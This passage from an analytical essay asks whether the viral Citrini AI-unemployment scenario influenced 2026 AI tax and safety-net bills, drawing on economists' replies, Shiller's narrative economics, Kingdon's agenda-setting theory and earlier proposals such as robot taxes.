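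Rajan considers cheap, competitive AI more likely and wants governments to encourage it. Governments could regulate AI prices, or refuse to protect the companies that build models from those that copy them. This conflicts with Citrini's idea of a public claim on AI's returns, because competition would leave less to claim. The AI agent in Citrini's scenario already costs only $200 a month, so cheap AI doesn't settle their dispute, which is about whether firms pass the savings on to customers or spend them on more AI.

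If a few companies did come to dominate, Rajan would tax them, their employees and their shareholders. But officials would have to identify the unusual profits and distinguish workers displaced by AI from those who lost jobs because business was bad. Generous unemployment support for everyone would remove the need to distinguish between workers, but employers would have to offer more to attract them. Under the Kelly bill, for example, someone who had earned $60,000 a year would receive about $865 a week, while a new job at $40,000 a year pays about $770 a week. This objection is strongest when there are plenty of vacancies and weaker in a slump like Citrini's.

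Rajan recommends a somewhat better safety net and encouragement for firms to create jobs and retrain workers. He also worries that any policy that cut the AI companies' profits would make it harder for them to repay their debts, which could start a financial crisis of its own.

### Other replies to the scenario

Neil Shearing of Capital Economics was more confident about what governments could do. In a late February reply to Citrini, he said governments could tax excess profits and redistribute the money through public spending, and that the pandemic had shown they would act on a large scale when they had to. In Rajan's competitive future, though, there would be little excess profit to tax. Reuters' *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* warned that fiscal and monetary policy could be too slow for short-term disruption, even if the fear of AI was overdone.

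*The 2028 AI Crisis We Fear Versus the One We Should* (2026), a column from Shanghai's City News Service, argued that governments should help people retrain and change jobs instead of protecting tasks that AI will transform anyway. Khanna (2026), in *Singapore’s AI push needs a defensive shield to protect workers*, proposed wage insurance. Wage insurance would avoid Rajan's objection to generous benefits because people receive it only after they take a new job. Kaminska, who wanted employers to give displaced workers shares, called political intervention essential.

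Several of these writers asked for a policy response even though they thought the forecast was wrong. Built In's *Will Agentic AI Actually Crash the Global Economy in 2 Years?* (2026) also calls a total collapse unlikely, since firms would probably cut AI investment if demand fell, but says that acting early can keep the economy stable. The claim in the Business Times is right to the extent that, within three weeks of publication, Citrini's scenario had prompted economists and columnists to discuss what governments should do about a crisis that many of them did not expect.

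Others thought the story was the wrong place to start. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, accepts some of Citrini's observations about particular companies but objects to inferring from failing companies that the economy will fail, because when one company loses revenue, somebody else saves money. Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* also separates Citrini's claims about industries from its claims about the whole economy, and notes that Citrini has no explicit model to support its claims about the economy.

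Their objection matters for policy because it is about how the crisis would happen, while Rajan's is mostly about how soon. If Citrini is only a few years early, wage insurance or an automatic trigger would still be useful. If Albrecht is right that the savings reach consumers, spending would not collapse, so no new tax would be needed to restore it, and taxing AI would reduce the savings.

### How stories spread

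Robert Shiller, an economist at Yale, compares the spread of economic stories to an epidemic in the book *Narrative Economics* (2019). A simple version of the model uses S for the share of people who haven't heard a story, T for the share who are talking about it, c for how readily they pass it on and r for how quickly they lose interest:

Daily change in T = c × S × T − r × T

The number of people talking about the story grows as long as c × S is greater than r. If c is 0.5 and r is 0.1, each person at first passes the story to five others before losing interest. Talk peaks when 20% of people have yet to hear it.

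The formula does not depend on whether the story is true. Strong emotion probably helps the story spread, and Exponential View (2026) counted 3.4 negative or crisis words in the scenario for every positive one. Critics also spread the story by telling their readers about it. Bordoloi (2026) received the scenario from someone who sent it with the urgency of gossip, then dismissed it as "AI apocalypse porn" in *A Citrini research blows the AI-doomsday bugle, crashes the market*.

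But attention fades quickly. With r at 0.1, the number of people talking halves about every week once there is nobody new to tell. Sanders introduced his bill 116 days after Citrini published, when about one in 100,000 of those people would still be talking about the scenario. These rates are only illustrative, but Congress takes months to draft a bill, while a viral post rarely holds attention for more than a few weeks. Noahpinion says a big post about AI goes viral every couple of weeks, and gives Matt Shumer's "Something Big is Happening" as the one before Citrini's. A legislator worried about AI and jobs in June could have got that worry from any of these posts.

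One of Shiller's examples shows how a doubtful story can still help a policy. In 1974 the economist Arthur Laffer supposedly drew a curve on a restaurant napkin to show that, above a certain tax rate, a tax cut brings in more revenue. The story spread after the journalist Jude Wanniski wrote about it in 1978. Most economists doubted that American taxes were that high, but in 1981 Congress cut the top rate of income tax from 70% to 50%. Jack Kemp and William Roth had introduced their tax-cut bill in 1977, though, before the story became famous, so the story at most helped to win support for an existing proposal.

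### How an issue reaches the agenda

The political scientist John Kingdon found that specialists often develop a proposal first and then wait for a problem to attach it to. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. A proposal has its best chance when officials are paying attention to a suitable problem and the political mood is favourable. Kingdon called such a moment a "policy window", and it usually closes quickly.

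Citrini's scenario could help open one. It drew attention to a problem and gave people in different departments the same example. A finance ministry can ask how much tax the former product manager no longer pays, and a labour ministry can ask which benefits an Uber driver could claim. Officials were interested in the subject. In *Look East to understand how AI is shaping the future*, Liu describes conversations with hundreds of asset managers, pension funds, central banks and treasuries. One of the three recurring questions was how bad the disruption to jobs would be. Liu cites Citrini's report, but the conversations aren't evidence that it prompted the question.

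Kingdon also gives reasons for doubt. He found that news coverage influenced the agenda less than he had expected. A dramatic event seldom keeps an issue on the agenda unless it confirms an existing worry or similar events follow. People were already worried about AI and jobs in February 2026, but unemployment fell to 4.0% by November. The record-low labour share fits Citrini's scenario better, although it is harder to turn into a news story than a wave of layoffs.

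Kingdon distinguishes between getting a subject onto the agenda and choosing among possible measures. A frightening story helps much more with the first. It can persuade a senator that AI threatens jobs without helping the senator decide whether to tax tokens, chips or profits.

### How a vivid story can lead to bad law

A law based on the scenario's most memorable scenes would probably concentrate on layoffs and overlook the people whom firms never hired.

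The story also changes as people repeat it. City News Service describes a crisis that begins when AI models fail and automated trading makes the panic worse. In Citrini's scenario, AI causes the crisis by working well. Someone who knew only the City News Service version might reasonably ask for tighter rules on trading software, which would not help the product manager. OECD's automated summary, *Citrini Research Warns of AI-Driven Economic Disruption and Calls for AI Tax* (2026), names Shah as Citrini's leader, although van Geelen founded the firm. It also presents Shah's call for a windfall tax as part of Citrini's report.

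Fear could also do economic damage. In June, *Nobel laureate economist warns AI jobs apocalypse fears could become a self-fulfilling* (Roytburg, 2026) reported Shiller's warning that expecting mass job losses could help cause them. If fear led all white-collar workers to cut their discretionary spending by 2%, the total would fall as much as if 2% of them had lost their jobs and stopped such spending altogether. A politician who uses the scenario to win support for a safety net may therefore add to the damage until the safety net is in place.

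Some laws can still be useful when the story behind them turns out to be wrong. In 1962, when many Americans feared that automation would leave them without work, Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act to retrain workers whose skills had become obsolete. Mass unemployment never came, and the rate averaged 3.8% in 1966. The programme shifted towards helping poor people and young people who had trouble finding any job. Giving the government half of every large AI company would be much harder to redirect or undo. Congress could reasonably act on a doubtful forecast when the measure is cheap or easy to reverse, but it should want better evidence before taking stakes that large.

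Writing the law before a crisis also reduces the risk. Three months before the scenario appeared, Kevin O'Neil of the Rockefeller Foundation argued in *Taxing AI to serve public good* (November 2025) that crises change minds fast and that governments should prepare good options instead of improvising.

### What came before the scenario

O'Neil's column also contains much of Citrini's budget argument. He estimates that about 85% of federal revenue comes from taxing people and their work, and warns that mass job losses could cause a fiscal crisis. He repeats Dario Amodei's 2025 warning that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within five years, a range that includes the scenario's 10.2%. He suggests taxing AI's energy, chips or computing time as a remedy.

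He also mentions that Bill Gates proposed a "robot tax" in 2017 and that Bernie Sanders later took up the idea. Sam Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, which O'Neil quotes, proposed an annual tax on large companies that they would pay in shares. The main ideas in the 2026 debate therefore all had earlier versions:

| Date | Earlier proposal | Similar proposal in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
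| 2017 | Gates's robot tax | Shah's displacement tax |
| 2021 | Altman's tax payable in company shares | Sanders bill |
| 2023 | Raghavan and Schneier's fee on AI-generated words | Casar's token tax |
| Early 2025 | Altman's talks about a government stake in OpenAI | OpenAI's reported offer of 5% |
| September 2025 | Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Kelly bill |
| November 2025 | O’Neil's tax on energy, chips or computing time | Citrini's Transition Economy Act |

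These similarities show that people in Washington didn't need Citrini to think of taxing AI or sharing its profits, though they don't show that the later authors copied the earlier ones.

### Whether the scenario influenced the 2026 bills

The Sanders, Casar and Kelly bills, OpenAI's policy paper and Anthropic's economic framework all came after the scenario. But so many people were already working on the subject that some of these would probably have appeared anyway.

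Evidence that sponsors relied on the scenario is much weaker. Sanders and Casar don't credit it in the documents they published with their bills, although either may have mentioned Citrini elsewhere. Politicians also don't always name what influenced them, and a think piece by an investment firm with money at stake would be an awkward source for Sanders to cite in a bill against billionaires.

Statements by international officials are no clearer. Business Today set Kristalina Georgieva's warning about jobs beside Shah's call for a tax, but the IMF had published its estimates of 40% and 60% in January 2024. Federal Reserve governor Cook spoke about unemployment from AI two days after the memo appeared, which shows only that she and Citrini were addressing the same problem at the same time. The OECD entry, from a monitor that collects reports about AI, carries a notice that it does not represent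 the organisation's official views.

To show that the scenario changed a proposal, a researcher would need to find a distinctive idea from the memo in a bill. The shrinking tax base doesn't qualify, because O'Neil had already written about it. The most distinctive features of Citrini's two laws are a tax on inference compute and a combination of a wealth fund and a royalty. Casar's bill would instead tax tokens or sales, and Sanders's would take shares without a royalty, so neither bill's main terms are evidence of Citrini's influence.

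Kelly's plan is the most useful test because he published a version before the scenario. The 2025 roadmap relied on contributions from AI companies, while the 2026 bill has three taxes, including one on excess profits. Shah and Shearing had both called for something similar in February. But taxes on excess profits are an old idea, and OpenAI and Anthropic had also published their plans by the time Kelly introduced the bill. The dates alone can't show why he made the change, but early drafts or an account from his staff could.
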